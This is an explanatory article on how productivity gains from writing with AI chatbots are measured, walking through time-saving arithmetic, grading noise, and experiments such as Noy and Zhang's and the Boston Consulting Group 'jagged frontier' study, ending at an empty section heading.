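# How productivity gains from writing with AI chatbots are measured, and what the measurements miss

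## What counts as a productivity gain in writing

An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that responds to typed requests in ordinary language. It can draft a text from a short instruction or revise one that a person has written, and people use it for emails, reports, cover letters and school essays. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, psychologists and education researchers have tried to measure how much chatbots help writers. Most report that people finish sooner, that graders give the text higher marks, or both. Some also then take the chatbot away and test what the writers can do alone.

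Estimates of productivity gains from writing with AI chatbots come from timed experiments, trials in workplaces and schools, surveys and chat records, and they vary considerably. This is partly because researchers use "productivity gain" for different quantities, but the age of the model also matters. Experiments take a long time to publish. For example, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, October 2026) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

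### Output per hour when the output is a text

Economists measure productivity by dividing what people produce by what goes into producing it. The most common version, labour productivity, counts only working time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods, defines it as the ratio of real output (goods and services, adjusted for price changes) to hours worked. A bakery that goes from 50 loaves per hour of work to 60 has raised its labour productivity by 20%, even if the gain came from a better oven and the bakers are no more skilled. Similarly, when someone writes more per hour with a chatbot, the increase alone doesn't show whether they have become a better writer.

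Writing has no standard unit of output. Counting words rewards padding, and a 900-word memo is rarely worth three 300-word memos. Statisticians can use prices to add up unlike goods, but internal memos aren't sold, so they have no price. It is also hard to divide credit for a text among the people who worked on it. The bureau publishes no productivity figures by occupation because, as its *Questions and Answers* page explains, when a factory needs both a machine operator and an engineer, there is no clear way to divide the product between them. The same problem arises when one person researches a report, another drafts it and a third approves it.

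Researchers measure writing productivity by the task. They give everyone the same brief, such as a short press release, and record how many minutes each person takes. Because faster texts may be worse, careful researchers also ask graders who do not know which writers had AI to mark the texts. Others give every writer the same amount of time and compare only the marks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) tested ChatGPT on professionals and combined speed and marks into earnings per minute, since participants earned more for better-graded work.

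### Time saving, speed ratio and tasks per hour

Suppose a press release takes 25 minutes to write without AI and 15 minutes with it. The writer saves 10 minutes out of 25, or 40% of the time. The speed ratio is the old time divided by the new one, 25/15, or about 1.67. Output rises from 2.4 press releases an hour to 4, an increase of 67%. These figures all describe the same gain. If s is the time saving as a fraction, the speed ratio is 1/(1 − s) and the increase in output per hour is s/(1 − s).

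| Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saving | Speed ratio | Extra tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.5 | 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 25 | 15 | 40% | 1.67 | 67% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 25 | 5 | 80% | 5 | 400% |

A productivity gain can be reported as time saved or as extra output, and the two figures are close when the saving is small. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2023), in *Big Productivity Gains in Office Use of AI*, gives the example of a task that drops from 6 minutes to 5, which takes 17% less time and allows 20% more tasks per hour. The gap widens with larger savings. Noy and Zhang reported that ChatGPT users took 17 minutes instead of 27, or 37% less time. Nielsen, in *ChatGPT Lifts Business Professionals' Productivity and Improves Work Quality*, presented the same result, also correctly, as 59% more documents a day.

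Journalists sometimes write "faster" when they mean "in less time". The Decoder, in *ChatGPT boosts productivity and quality for educated professionals, MIT study finds*, described a 40% cut in time as work done 40% faster. Taken literally, 40% faster means 1.4 times the speed, which saves only about 29% of the time.

The average speedup also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one writer goes from 20 minutes to 10 and a colleague stays at 20. Their speed ratios are 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5, but their combined time fell from 40 minutes to 30, a ratio of 1.33. Averaging individual ratios tends to give a larger number than comparing total minutes.

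None of these figures is the gain for a whole job. Someone who spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing, and saves 40% of that time, frees 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week. Cunningham's *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026) gives a general formula. If a share w of working time speeds up by a ratio r, and the worker keeps doing the tasks in the same proportions, total output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − w) + w/r). In this example w is 0.2 and r is about 1.67, so a 67% gain in writing speed raises total output by about 9%. The gain can be larger if the worker shifts towards the tasks that got quicker. This is why METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, can get a gain of either 33% or 50% from the same speed-up, depending on whether it counts the tasks people did before they had AI or the tasks they did afterwards.

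### Marks and standard deviations

Gains in quality are hard to compare with gains in quantity. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) gives the example of comparing five more lines of code per hour with one more point on a ten-point creativity scale. Coupé and Wu collected 45 papers. Of the studies they could use, 35 measured quantity, such as speed or number of items, and 25 measured quality, with some measuring both. They converted every result they could into a percentage change, and their preferred average is a 17% gain. This is a reasonable way to summarise a messy literature, but the average combines measures such as speed with graders' opinions, so it doesn't mean that tasks took 17% less time.

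Percentage gains in marks also depend on how the scale is numbered. If graders use a scale from 1 to 7 and the average mark rises from 4 to 5, the gain is 25%. Relabelling the same scale 0 to 6 makes it a rise from 3 to 4, or 33%, though the texts are the same. Nielsen raises this objection to expressing Noy and Zhang's quality result as a percentage, but MIT News reported the result as an 18% improvement, and that figure has circulated widely.

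The usual remedy is to divide the gain by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The result shows how big the gain is compared with the ordinary differences between people, whatever the scale. Contractor and Reyes, for example, let some of their 211 undergraduates use AI while studying a new topic, and those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they then took unaided. That was 0.28 SD, which implies an SD of about 26 points. On a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift a student from the middle of the class to just above the 60th percentile.

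The size of an SD depends on how spread out the scores are, however. A week later, the gap in the same experiment had shrunk by almost half in points, to 3.9, but only by a quarter in SDs, to 0.21, because scores on the second test had a narrower spread. The same improvement will also look larger in SDs in a group of similar people than in a mixed one, so an effect of 0.4 SD among hand-picked consultants and one of 0.4 SD in a secondary school may not be equally large in practice.

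### What would have happened without AI

Every figure so far compares the time or mark with AI to the time or mark without it. No single writer can provide both for the same task, because a person who has just written a memo with a chatbot cannot write it again fresh without one. The missing result, which is what would have happened otherwise, is called the counterfactual. Much of the difference between good and bad studies is in how they estimate it.

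Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't can misstate how much time it saves. If the users in an office finish their memos in 20 minutes and everyone else takes 30, the chatbot may have saved 10 minutes. But the users may already have been faster writers, or they may have used it for the easy memos and written the hard ones without it. Anything other than the AI's help that changes the measured difference is a confound. Confounds can also hide a real saving, for example if the slowest writers are the most eager to use the chatbot. Comparing people with their own past work has the same problem, since they may have become faster through practice.

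A randomised experiment deals with this by letting chance decide who may use AI. The people who work without it form the control group, which serves as the counterfactual. With several hundred people, random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of fast typists in both groups, and it also roughly balances other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. In a small experiment the groups can still be uneven, so researchers report a range of uncertainty around each result.

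The meaning of an experiment's result depends on what the control group was doing. Contractor and Reyes point out that some experiments on learning compare AI with a strong alternative, such as active learning in class or note-taking, while most readers want to know how AI compares with whatever students normally do. AI could have a small effect compared with a good teacher and a large effect compared with a search engine. Random assignment also determines only who is allowed to use AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about 70% of the students with permission used it, so the gap between the groups measures the effect of access, and the effect on those who used the tool was probably larger.

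### Assisted performance and learning

A randomised experiment can establish that people write better and faster while they have a chatbot, but this assisted performance doesn't show that they have become better writers. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for repeatedly confusing performance with learning. They define performance as what someone visibly does during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that the person can keep and apply elsewhere alone. A student who crams, for example, can do well on a test the next morning and remember little of the material later. They criticise a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that covered 69 studies of "student learning" and found an effect of about 0.7 SD on academic performance. They suspect that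 most of this effect was immediate success at the task.

Researchers usually test for learning by measuring unassisted performance, meaning how well the same person does later without the AI. Some studies that sound like tests of learning skip that step. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, pools 10 studies of learning and finds no reliable overall effect, but in some of them students still had the AI during the exam, so the pooled result mixes assisted and unassisted performance. The timing of the unassisted test also matters. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) includes an unaided exercise straight after the AI task and calls the result "carry over", on the grounds that an immediate follow-up, without a new task calling for the same skills, cannot show durable skill.

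Whether faster writing counts as a productivity gain depends on who is writing. For a professional, the text is usually the goal. If a press release takes 15 minutes instead of 25 and the client is as happy as before, the firm has gained 10 minutes, whether or not the writer learned anything. A student writes an essay on carbon capture in order to learn, and the teacher reads it as a sign that the student has learned. *Generativism* (2026) argues that the teacher can no longer infer this once the student can delegate the work, because the essay may look the same even if the student hasn't learned. A student who saves 40% of the writing time may simply get 40% less practice, or may spend the ten minutes saved on reading and learn more overall.

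The two cases overlap somewhat. Junior lawyers and analysts also learn their trade by drafting, so saving time could mean they learn less, which no productivity figure would show until years later.

The two measures could diverge because of what psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, use the term for physical actions that reduce the mental work a task demands, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. A writer can hand work to a chatbot, including recalling facts, ordering an argument and noticing where it is weak. Because doing this work also helps people remember and understand a subject, the text can improve while the writer learns less from producing it.

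Evidence for such a trade-off predates chatbots. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which people who offloaded more did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test. Other evidence suggests that offloading does not always do harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points to meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving, but treats whether generative AI has similar effects as an open empirical question. That seems right, because a calculator does the sums and leaves the reasoning to the student, while a chatbot, as *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) notes, can do the reasoning too.

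*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) imagines two people who each turn to AI ten times, one to polish the language and the other to produce the central argument. Both would have the same count in a usage log, and their texts might earn the same marks. Finding out whether their skills have diverged requires testing them without the chatbot. According to Contractor and Reyes, the few studies that have done this with workers have had mixed results.

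## Timed experiments on set writing tasks

The widely quoted figures for writing with ChatGPT, 40% less time and 18% better quality, come from one online experiment. Noy and Zhang, then economics PhD students at MIT, ran it between 27 January and 21 February 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5. Their working paper of March 2023 covers 444 people, and the version published in *Science* that July covers 453. Several numbers changed between the two versions, one of them by a lot.

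### How the experiment worked

Noy and Zhang recruited college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person got two writing tasks from their own line of work, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. In one, according to MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, participants planned an analysis to help a company decide which customers to send push notifications to. Most participants said they had done similar work before.

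Writers did the first task without a chatbot, which gave a baseline for each of them. Half were then randomly assigned to have ChatGPT for the second task. Both groups had taken a little over 26 minutes on average for the first. The ChatGPT group opened an account, got a short introduction and were told they could use it if they found it useful. The control group signed up for Overleaf, an online editor for technical documents, so that both groups had the inconvenience of registering for something. Fewer than 5% of the control group went on to use Overleaf.

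Participants got $10 plus a bonus of up to $14 for good work, and earned about $17 an hour on average, compared with Prolific's usual $12. Some got $1 for every grade point. Others got an extra $3 on top of that for a grade of 6 or 7, as a test of whether people would work harder when top marks were worth more. The remaining 20% had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task.

Three experienced professionals from the writers' occupations marked each text from 1 to 7, as if they had come across it at work. They didn't know who had used ChatGPT, and they earned more when their marks agreed with other graders'. The marks correlated at only 0.44, so a single grade is a noisy measure.

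Participants reported how long they took, but people can misjudge that, so the survey software also saved a copy of each text every minute. From these copies, Noy and Zhang could work out how long someone had been active and see when a large block of text appeared at once, presumably pasted from ChatGPT. The two time measures gave very similar results.

### The results in both versions

| | Working paper (March 2023) | *Science* version (July 2023) |
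|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Minutes on second task, control / ChatGPT | 27 / 17 | 27 / 17 |
| Reported time saving | 10 minutes, 37% | 11 minutes, 40% |
| Average grade, control / ChatGPT | 3.79 / 4.54 | 3.80 / 4.53 |
| Dropout, control / ChatGPT | 5% / 10% | 6% / 11% |
| Grade gain when everyone had 15 minutes | 0.39 SD | 0.33 SD |
| Share of ChatGPT group who said they submitted its first output unedited | 68% | 33% |

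Both versions report the same average time for each group, to the nearest minute. The extra minute in *Science* apparently comes from the statistical model, which compares how much each writer's time changed between the first and second tasks.

### Combining marks and minutes

Noy and Zhang's working paper combines speed and quality into one measure, earnings per minute, and the group averages can be combined in the same way. The control group averaged 3.79 grade points in 27 minutes, or 0.140 points per minute. The ChatGPT group averaged 4.54 points in 17 minutes, or 0.267 per minute. The ChatGPT group therefore took 37% less time, a speed ratio of 1.59, and earned about 90% more grade points per minute. For participants on the plain bonus of $1 per point, the bonus rose from 14 cents a minute to 27.

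Like a percentage gain in marks, this figure changes with the numbering of the scale. Counted from 0 to 6, the averages would be 2.79 and 3.54, and the gain would be about 100%. The gain also depends on what else the writer gets paid for, and on which marks are worth anything to the reader:

| What counts as output | Control, per minute | ChatGPT, per minute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished texts, whatever their grade | 0.037 | 0.059 | 59% |
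| Pay: half of the $10 fee plus $1 per grade point | 33 cents | 56 cents | 72% |
| Grade points, scale from 1 to 7 | 0.140 | 0.267 | 90% |
| Grade points, scale from 0 to 6 | 0.103 | 0.208 | 102% |
| Only grade points above 3 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 210% |

Every row uses the same speed ratio, 1.59. The quality factor varies, and it can be nearly anything, because nobody knows how much better a 5 is than a 4, or whether a text that scores 3 is worth having at all. A company that needs one excellent press release can't substitute two mediocre ones, however quickly they were written.

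A smaller problem is that the ChatGPT group already had slightly higher grades on the first task, 3.89 against 3.72. Chance can easily produce a lead like that, but it is nearly a quarter of the gap on the second task, and subtracting it cuts the 90% to about 83%. In the *Science* version, Noy and Zhang treat time and grades as separate outcomes, which is better because readers can then decide how much the higher grades are worth.

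### Control participants who used ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang could not stop the control group from using ChatGPT, and they estimate from reports and snapshots that 10 to 20% of the group used it during the tasks. About 30% of participants had used it before the experiment. In the group with access, 81% chose to use it on the second task.

Both of these shrink the 10-minute gap, so it understates how much time ChatGPT saved the people who used it. Economists often correct for this by dividing the difference in results between the groups by the difference in use. Use differed by 61 to 71 percentage points, which implies a saving of 14 to 16 minutes, perhaps half the task time, for people whose use depended on which group they were in. The correction assumes that being offered ChatGPT changed people's times only if they used it, which seems plausible here. Noy and Zhang make a similar upward adjustment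 in their supplement and describe the headline figures as lower bounds.

Researchers now have to work harder to keep control groups from using AI. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two online writing experiments using software that required full-screen mode, blocked pasting from outside and saved the text every five seconds. They also looked for control participants who typed with suspiciously few pauses or corrections, and found one. After their checks, they excluded about 30 people from the first experiment and 35 from the second, in roughly equal numbers from the groups with and without AI. They acknowledge that participants could still have copied text from a phone, though they think this was rare.

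### Unequal dropout

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. In the working paper, 5% of the control group and 10% of the ChatGPT group dropped out. If the people who dropped out of the ChatGPT group were slow writers, or found it hard to register for ChatGPT, those who stayed would be faster on average than the full group would have been.

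Noy and Zhang deal with people dropping out partly by comparing each person with their own performance on the first task. If slow writers left, the remaining ones would have been fast on the first task too, so the comparison would remove the difference. Noy and Zhang say this should eliminate the problem, which is a bit too strong, because someone who left because ChatGPT didn't help them might have taken an ordinary amount of time on the first task, and the baseline wouldn't reveal that.

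Noy and Zhang also calculated Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, which show how far the most extreme patterns of dropout could move the result. The control group kept 95% of its people and the ChatGPT group kept 90%. To even this up, the researcher deletes about 5% of the remaining control group, once removing the slowest writers and once the fastest, and recalculates the time saving each time. The published averages allow a rough estimate. If control times follow a bell curve with an SD of about 13 minutes, deleting the slowest 5% lowers their average by about a minute and a half, so the saving would be around 8.5 minutes instead of 10. Noy and Zhang report that their main results hold under their own bounds, and this estimate suggests that's because dropout of this size can't create a 10-minute gap.

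### Everyone gets 15 minutes

When people choose how long to write, a difference in grades is hard to interpret. Someone with ChatGPT might stop early and accept a lower grade than they could have earned, or use the time saved to improve the text. Giving one group exactly 15 minutes per task avoids this problem, since everyone in it spends the same time and only the tool differs.

ChatGPT raised grades by 0.39 SD in this group, close to the 0.45 SD among people who chose their own time. However, the group had only about 45 people with ChatGPT and 45 without, and their starting grades differed somewhat. In the working paper the p-value is 0.13, meaning that if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. In *Science* the estimate is 0.33 SD, which is also not statistically significant. These results are consistent with a real quality gain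 but are weak evidence for one. Most of the evidence for better grades comes from the other 80% of participants.

### Tasks that need no inside knowledge

The largest doubt about the 40% figure is whether it applies to ordinary work. Every task came with all the information the writer needed, and nobody checked the facts. Noy and Zhang explain that they hired anonymous people online, who had no employer or customers in common, and that they could not afford to pay graders to verify every claim. These choices still favored ChatGPT, which wrote fluent generic prose but was unreliable on facts.

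Checking could cancel much of the time saved. If verifying ChatGPT's text added four minutes that an unaided writer wouldn't need, the task would take 21 minutes instead of 17, and the saving would fall from 37% to 22%. Noy told MIT News that the speed benefit would be smaller in real work "because you need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts".

Noy and Zhang also asked participants later whether they used ChatGPT in their jobs. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. Those using it at work rated its usefulness 3.66 out of 5 after two weeks, lower than the 4.4 that users gave it during the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

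Later evidence supports this. OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), which summarizes experiments, concludes that gains depend on whether the task suits AI, how expert the user is and whether they can judge the output. Noy and Zhang's tasks suited AI, and the output needed little judging. Newer chatbots can search the web and read company files, so missing context limits them less than it did in 2023, but someone still has to supply the context and check the result.

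### Who wrote the texts

The headline figures don't measure how people used ChatGPT. Participants could have worked with it, for example by developing ideas together or improving its draft, or they could have pasted in the brief and submitted whatever came back. Noy and Zhang reasoned that people who were working with it would spend a fair amount of time editing or prompting again, and would get higher grades than ChatGPT's own texts. They found no evidence of either.

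In the working paper, 68% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output without editing it. In the *Science* version, the figure is 33%, and another 53% said they had edited the text before submitting. The 68% figure still circulates, but given the size of the revision, it is safer not to rely on it. How long people were active after pasting in text is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on what they reported. According to Noy and Zhang, those who said they had edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of them for two minutes or less. Many of the changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. People who spent longer after pasting didn't get better grades.

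In the most informative check, the graders also marked some raw ChatGPT output. People who used ChatGPT did no better than ChatGPT alone, so their average grade of 4.54 mostly reflects the quality of GPT-3.5's writing, and the experiment comes close to comparing professionals with the chatbot. The time saving measures how much writing effort ChatGPT replaced, and is little evidence of what people can achieve by collaborating with it. An experiment needs a third condition, AI on its own, to distinguish replacement from collaboration.

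Participants reported spending far more time editing than the snapshots suggest. In the working paper, people without ChatGPT said they spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half drafting and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share for drafting fell by more than half and the share for editing more than doubled, to more than eight of the 17 minutes. Some of this time may have gone to reading, or to asking ChatGPT for changes before pasting, which the snapshots would miss. People may also have called the whole process editing because they weren't drafting.

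Replacement also explains why ChatGPT narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. In the working paper, the correlation between people's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.49 in the control group and 0.25 with ChatGPT. In the *Science* version, writers who had started with low grades gained one or two points and also saved time, while those with high grades kept their grades and finished about 10 minutes sooner. This pattern, often described as AI helping the weakest most, is also what one would expect if most people handed in similar text from ChatGPT, whatever their own ability. The weaker writers didn't necessarily become more skilled, and Noy and Zhang gave nobody a later task without ChatGPT to test this.

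The pay may have encouraged people to stop early. Under the plain scheme, one more grade point was worth $1, or five minutes of work at Prolific's usual rate. An employee whose boss will remember a bad memo has more reason to keep editing. But when raising a grade from 5 to 6 was worth $4, the ChatGPT group still cut their time by a similar amount. It seems many people couldn't see how to improve the text or didn't think it needed improving. When Noy and Zhang offered some of the ChatGPT group a chance to revise their own first text, 19% replaced it with ChatGPT's version and 17% used ChatGPT to edit it, so quite a few thought its writing was better than theirs.

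### A much smaller saving in 2026

If ChatGPT replaced effort because its first draft was good enough, people should save less time when they don't think the draft is good enough. Two experiments by Jo and Raghavan help test this. They used GPT-5 mini, a much newer model than GPT-3.5, and recorded both the conversations and the texts. In Study 1, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In Study 2, 400 people wrote a product pitch for a digital camera in 100 to 125 words. Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned participants to write with or without AI. They also randomly assigned them to one of two promised bonuses, one for only the most original entries and the other for anyone who met a standard of technical quality.

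In Study 1, people with AI spent 18.6 minutes writing and people without it spent 20.6. This is a time saving of about 10% and a speed ratio of 1.11, far below Noy and Zhang's 1.59. AI users were also faster in Study 2. An experiment with workers in Argentina found a similarly small saving of about a minute.

Jo and Raghavan suggest two reasons. People who wanted a bonus for quality or originality could not rely on AI as much, and those with AI had to spend time reading, judging and revising what it wrote. The first reason can't fully explain the result, because Noy and Zhang also paid for quality and found a large time saving. The 18.6 minutes is also an average over both kinds of bonus, so it can't show that rewarding originality in particular slowed people down.

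The time limit probably explains part of the difference. Writers in Study 1 had 20 minutes, and only those whose story was too long or too short got up to five more. Unaided writers averaged 20.6 minutes, so at least one in eight must have used extra time. Without a limit, some of them would presumably have kept writing, and the saving would have been larger. Everyone also spent up to five minutes planning their story without AI, so it could not save them time at that stage. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, brainstorming took about a quarter of the time.

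The bigger reason, I suspect, is what people thought of the drafts.

Of the 100 people with AI in Study 1, 91 asked it for at least one complete story, and many found the result disappointing. Noy and Zhang's participants mostly used the first output with little or no change, while these writers asked for changes or rewrote it themselves. One of them, a novelist, told Jo and Raghavan, "I severely object to using AI in creative writing". Everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, so writers who objected to AI spent time on a tool they didn't want and then wrote the story anyway.

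Jo and Raghavan measured how much AI text people kept by counting the share of each final text that matched runs of words from the AI's replies and did not come from the writer's own prompts. Most people kept either a lot or very little. In Study 1, the half who kept the least still spent about three minutes composing prompts, so AI may have saved some of them no time. The two-minute average combines these people with others who kept most of a draft. People kept much more in Study 2, where the text was short and had to describe a given product. The median share was 87% when people were offered a bonus for technical quality and 67% when the bonus was for originality.

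The texts also changed more than in 2023. Jo and Raghavan measured how similar the stories and pitches were, mainly by using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. The AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. For instance, many of the AI's stories opened with someone waking up. Even after editing, the AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. Rewarding originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures in Study 2, but the effect in the smaller Study 1 was not statistically significant.

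AI also raised technical quality in both studies, and the bonus for originality lowered it slightly. A newer AI model, GPT-6 Luna, graded technical quality, and a person checked 40 of the stories, so these marks are not directly comparable with the grades that professionals gave in Noy and Zhang's study. Editing made the texts in Jo and Raghavan's experiments more distinctive, but it took up time that Noy and Zhang's participants had saved.

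### Minutes and effort

Time savings measure how long people worked, not how hard they had to think. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT raised participants' reported enjoyment of the tasks by about 0.5 SD, but enjoyment doesn't measure effort either. A study of a writing course at Iowa State University suggests that writing with AI demands more thought. Abram Anders of Iowa State and Emily Dux Speltz of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University followed 38 undergraduates who took the course in autumn 2023 or autumn 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* (2026).

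The students did exercises with AI and then wrote reflections on them, which the researchers analysed. In one exercise, students had to get the AI to produce something false but convincing, such as an invented event with made-up sources, to learn not to trust fluent prose. A journalism student found that ChatGPT wrote poor opening paragraphs for news stories until the student explained the rules for writing one and asked for comments on their own attempt. Anders and Dux Speltz conclude that effort moves from drafting to planning, evaluating and revising.

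This is plausible, and it fits the extra reading and judging that Jo and Raghavan describe. But the students had enrolled in a course about writing with AI and were taught to question its output, so they may have been unusually careful with it. They were also describing their own thinking, with no unaided group for comparison. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers don't claim AI made anyone a better writer, and they call for further studies of whether the changes last and lead to stronger writing. Without timings, we also can't tell whether the extra planning and checking took longer than the drafting it replaced.

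## How the quality of assisted writing is judged

Saving time is a productivity gain only if the text is still good enough. In most experiments, graders judge this without knowing which writers had access to AI. Researchers often give the graders a rubric that describes what earns each mark, and some now have an AI model do the marking instead. A text can earn a high mark and still contain false claims or make the same points as many other texts.

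### What a rubric rewards

Noy and Zhang let each grader set the standard. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) used a detailed rubric instead in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*. In November 2025 they gave 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan a business case in class, asking for about 180 words on how the university could get more alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. Some classes could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Others first played a game that taught causal reasoning, or how to explain why a plan should work and when it might fail. Some classes got both and some got neither.

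Twenty trained master's students marked the texts without knowing which group each came from, and three of them marked each text. They rated each text from 1 to 5 on how well it would make alumni aware of the merchandise, and again on how well it would get them to buy it. On awareness, a plan to send emails and post occasionally on social media counted as a 2. A plan using LinkedIn groups, reunions, anniversary collections and alumni ambassadors counted as a 5.

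Students with neither treatment had an estimated score of 2.09. ChatGPT added 0.86 points, and the reasoning game added nothing. A long list of sensible tactics scores well on a rubric like this, and chatbots are good at producing such lists. ChatGPT raised the number of ideas in a text by more than half a standard deviation. When Asirvatham and colleagues adjusted for the number and variety of ideas, the logic and the writing style, ChatGPT's advantage fell from 0.86 points to 0.36. They interpret the remaining 0.36 as a gain in substance, which is plausible, but it could also come from features of the text that they didn't measure.

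Two of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a third worked there while contributing to the study, and a fourth was a paid contractor. OpenAI writes in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". The researchers are more careful, and write that they cannot tell whether students gained any knowledge or only got a better text. The company's interests are less likely to have affected the main result, because it comes from human graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT.

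### How far graders agree

Graders often disagree about the same text. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, two graders' marks for the same text had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means one grader's marks don't help predict the other's.

Suppose each mark is the sum of the text's quality, as graders in general would see it, and the individual grader's random error. The correlation between two graders' marks is then the share of the variation in marks that reflects quality. At a correlation of 0.44, more than half of the variation in single marks is error. Averaging several graders' marks helps because their errors partly cancel. With k graders and a correlation of r, the share of variation in the average mark that reflects quality is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). This share is about 70% for Noy and Zhang's three graders, and reaching 90% would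 take 12 graders per text.

Errors of this size matter much more for one person's mark than for a group average. Noy and Zhang's results imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for a single mark, so the typical grader error is about 1 point, or just under 0.6 after averaging three graders. If two writers produced equally good texts, their average marks would still differ about a third of the time by 0.75 points or more, which is the gap between the ChatGPT group and the control group. With about 220 people in each group, the errors nearly cancel and typically shift that gap by about 0.05 points. The experiment can therefore show that ChatGPT raised marks on average, but it can't reliably show which individuals benefited.

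Noise in grading also produces false signs of improvement. Someone who gets a low mark on the first task may have been unlucky with the graders, and will tend to get a higher one next time even without help. Noy and Zhang could allow for this because the marks of unlucky writers in their control group rose too. A manager who gives a chatbot to the lowest-rated writers in an office and then sees their ratings rise has no control group for comparison.

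Effects measured in standard deviations shrink when grading is noisy, because errors spread the grades out and the gain is divided by that spread. Noy and Zhang's effect of 0.45 SD would be about 0.68 SD if the grades had no errors. Two studies can therefore report different effects for the same improvement because one had more consistent graders.

However, graders can agree without being accurate. Noy and Zhang paid graders $16, plus up to $8 for agreeing with other graders. The bonus gave them a reason to read carefully, but also to guess what everyone else would think, which could count against an unusual text. The Bocconi graders got no such bonus. They had a two-hour training session and another hour of practice, and on a related measure their agreement was only 0.275 for texts by students with neither treatment, compared with 0.534 for texts by students with ChatGPT alone.

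Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that texts written with ChatGPT are easier to grade because they look more like an expert's. Another possible reason is that the unaided texts had similar scores near the bottom of the scale, so graders had few real differences to agree about. Agreement across all four groups was 0.544, higher than in any single group, because the pooled texts include the large gap between texts written with and without ChatGPT.

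### Errors of fact

Averaging three graders' marks won't reveal a mistake that all three missed. A reader can tell whether a press release is clear and persuasive, but has to look up the sales figure in it to know whether that figure is right. Noy and Zhang's graders didn't check facts, partly because a task built around looking up one or two facts would have felt artificial.

One way around this is to set a task with a known right answer. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues did so in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in September 2023, which tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 small tasks for a new shoe, such as thinking of product ideas and writing a press release. The researchers expected GPT-4 to handle these tasks well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of them, took about 25% less time, and received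 marks more than 40% higher from graders.

The researchers gave the other half of the consultants a task designed to lie outside GPT-4's ability. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, but the notes contained clues that corrected it. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* explains that some AI answers look credible even when they are wrong. Asirvatham and colleagues give the drop as 19%, but a fall of 19 points from 84% is closer to 23%.

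Errors can quickly cancel out the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves a quarter of the time on each task but adds 19 wrong answers per hundred tasks. If a colleague spots these errors and redoes the 19 tasks from scratch without AI, the saving falls from 25% to 6%. If nobody spots them, the measured saving stays at 25% and the client gets bad advice. Even text with no false claims can waste readers' time, which workplace studies have started to measure.

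*Organization Science* published the experiment in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), an article from Harvard's D^3 institute, but the experiment used the GPT-4 of 2023. Models have improved a great deal since. The brand task was hard because GPT-4 failed to combine two sources, which a current model might well manage. The 19 points therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the harm AI does to analysis today. The experiment does show that the same tool can make consultants do much better on one kind of task and similar consultants do worse on another that looks about as hard. To find out where this happens with a newer model, researchers need new tasks with known answers.

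### Sameness across many texts

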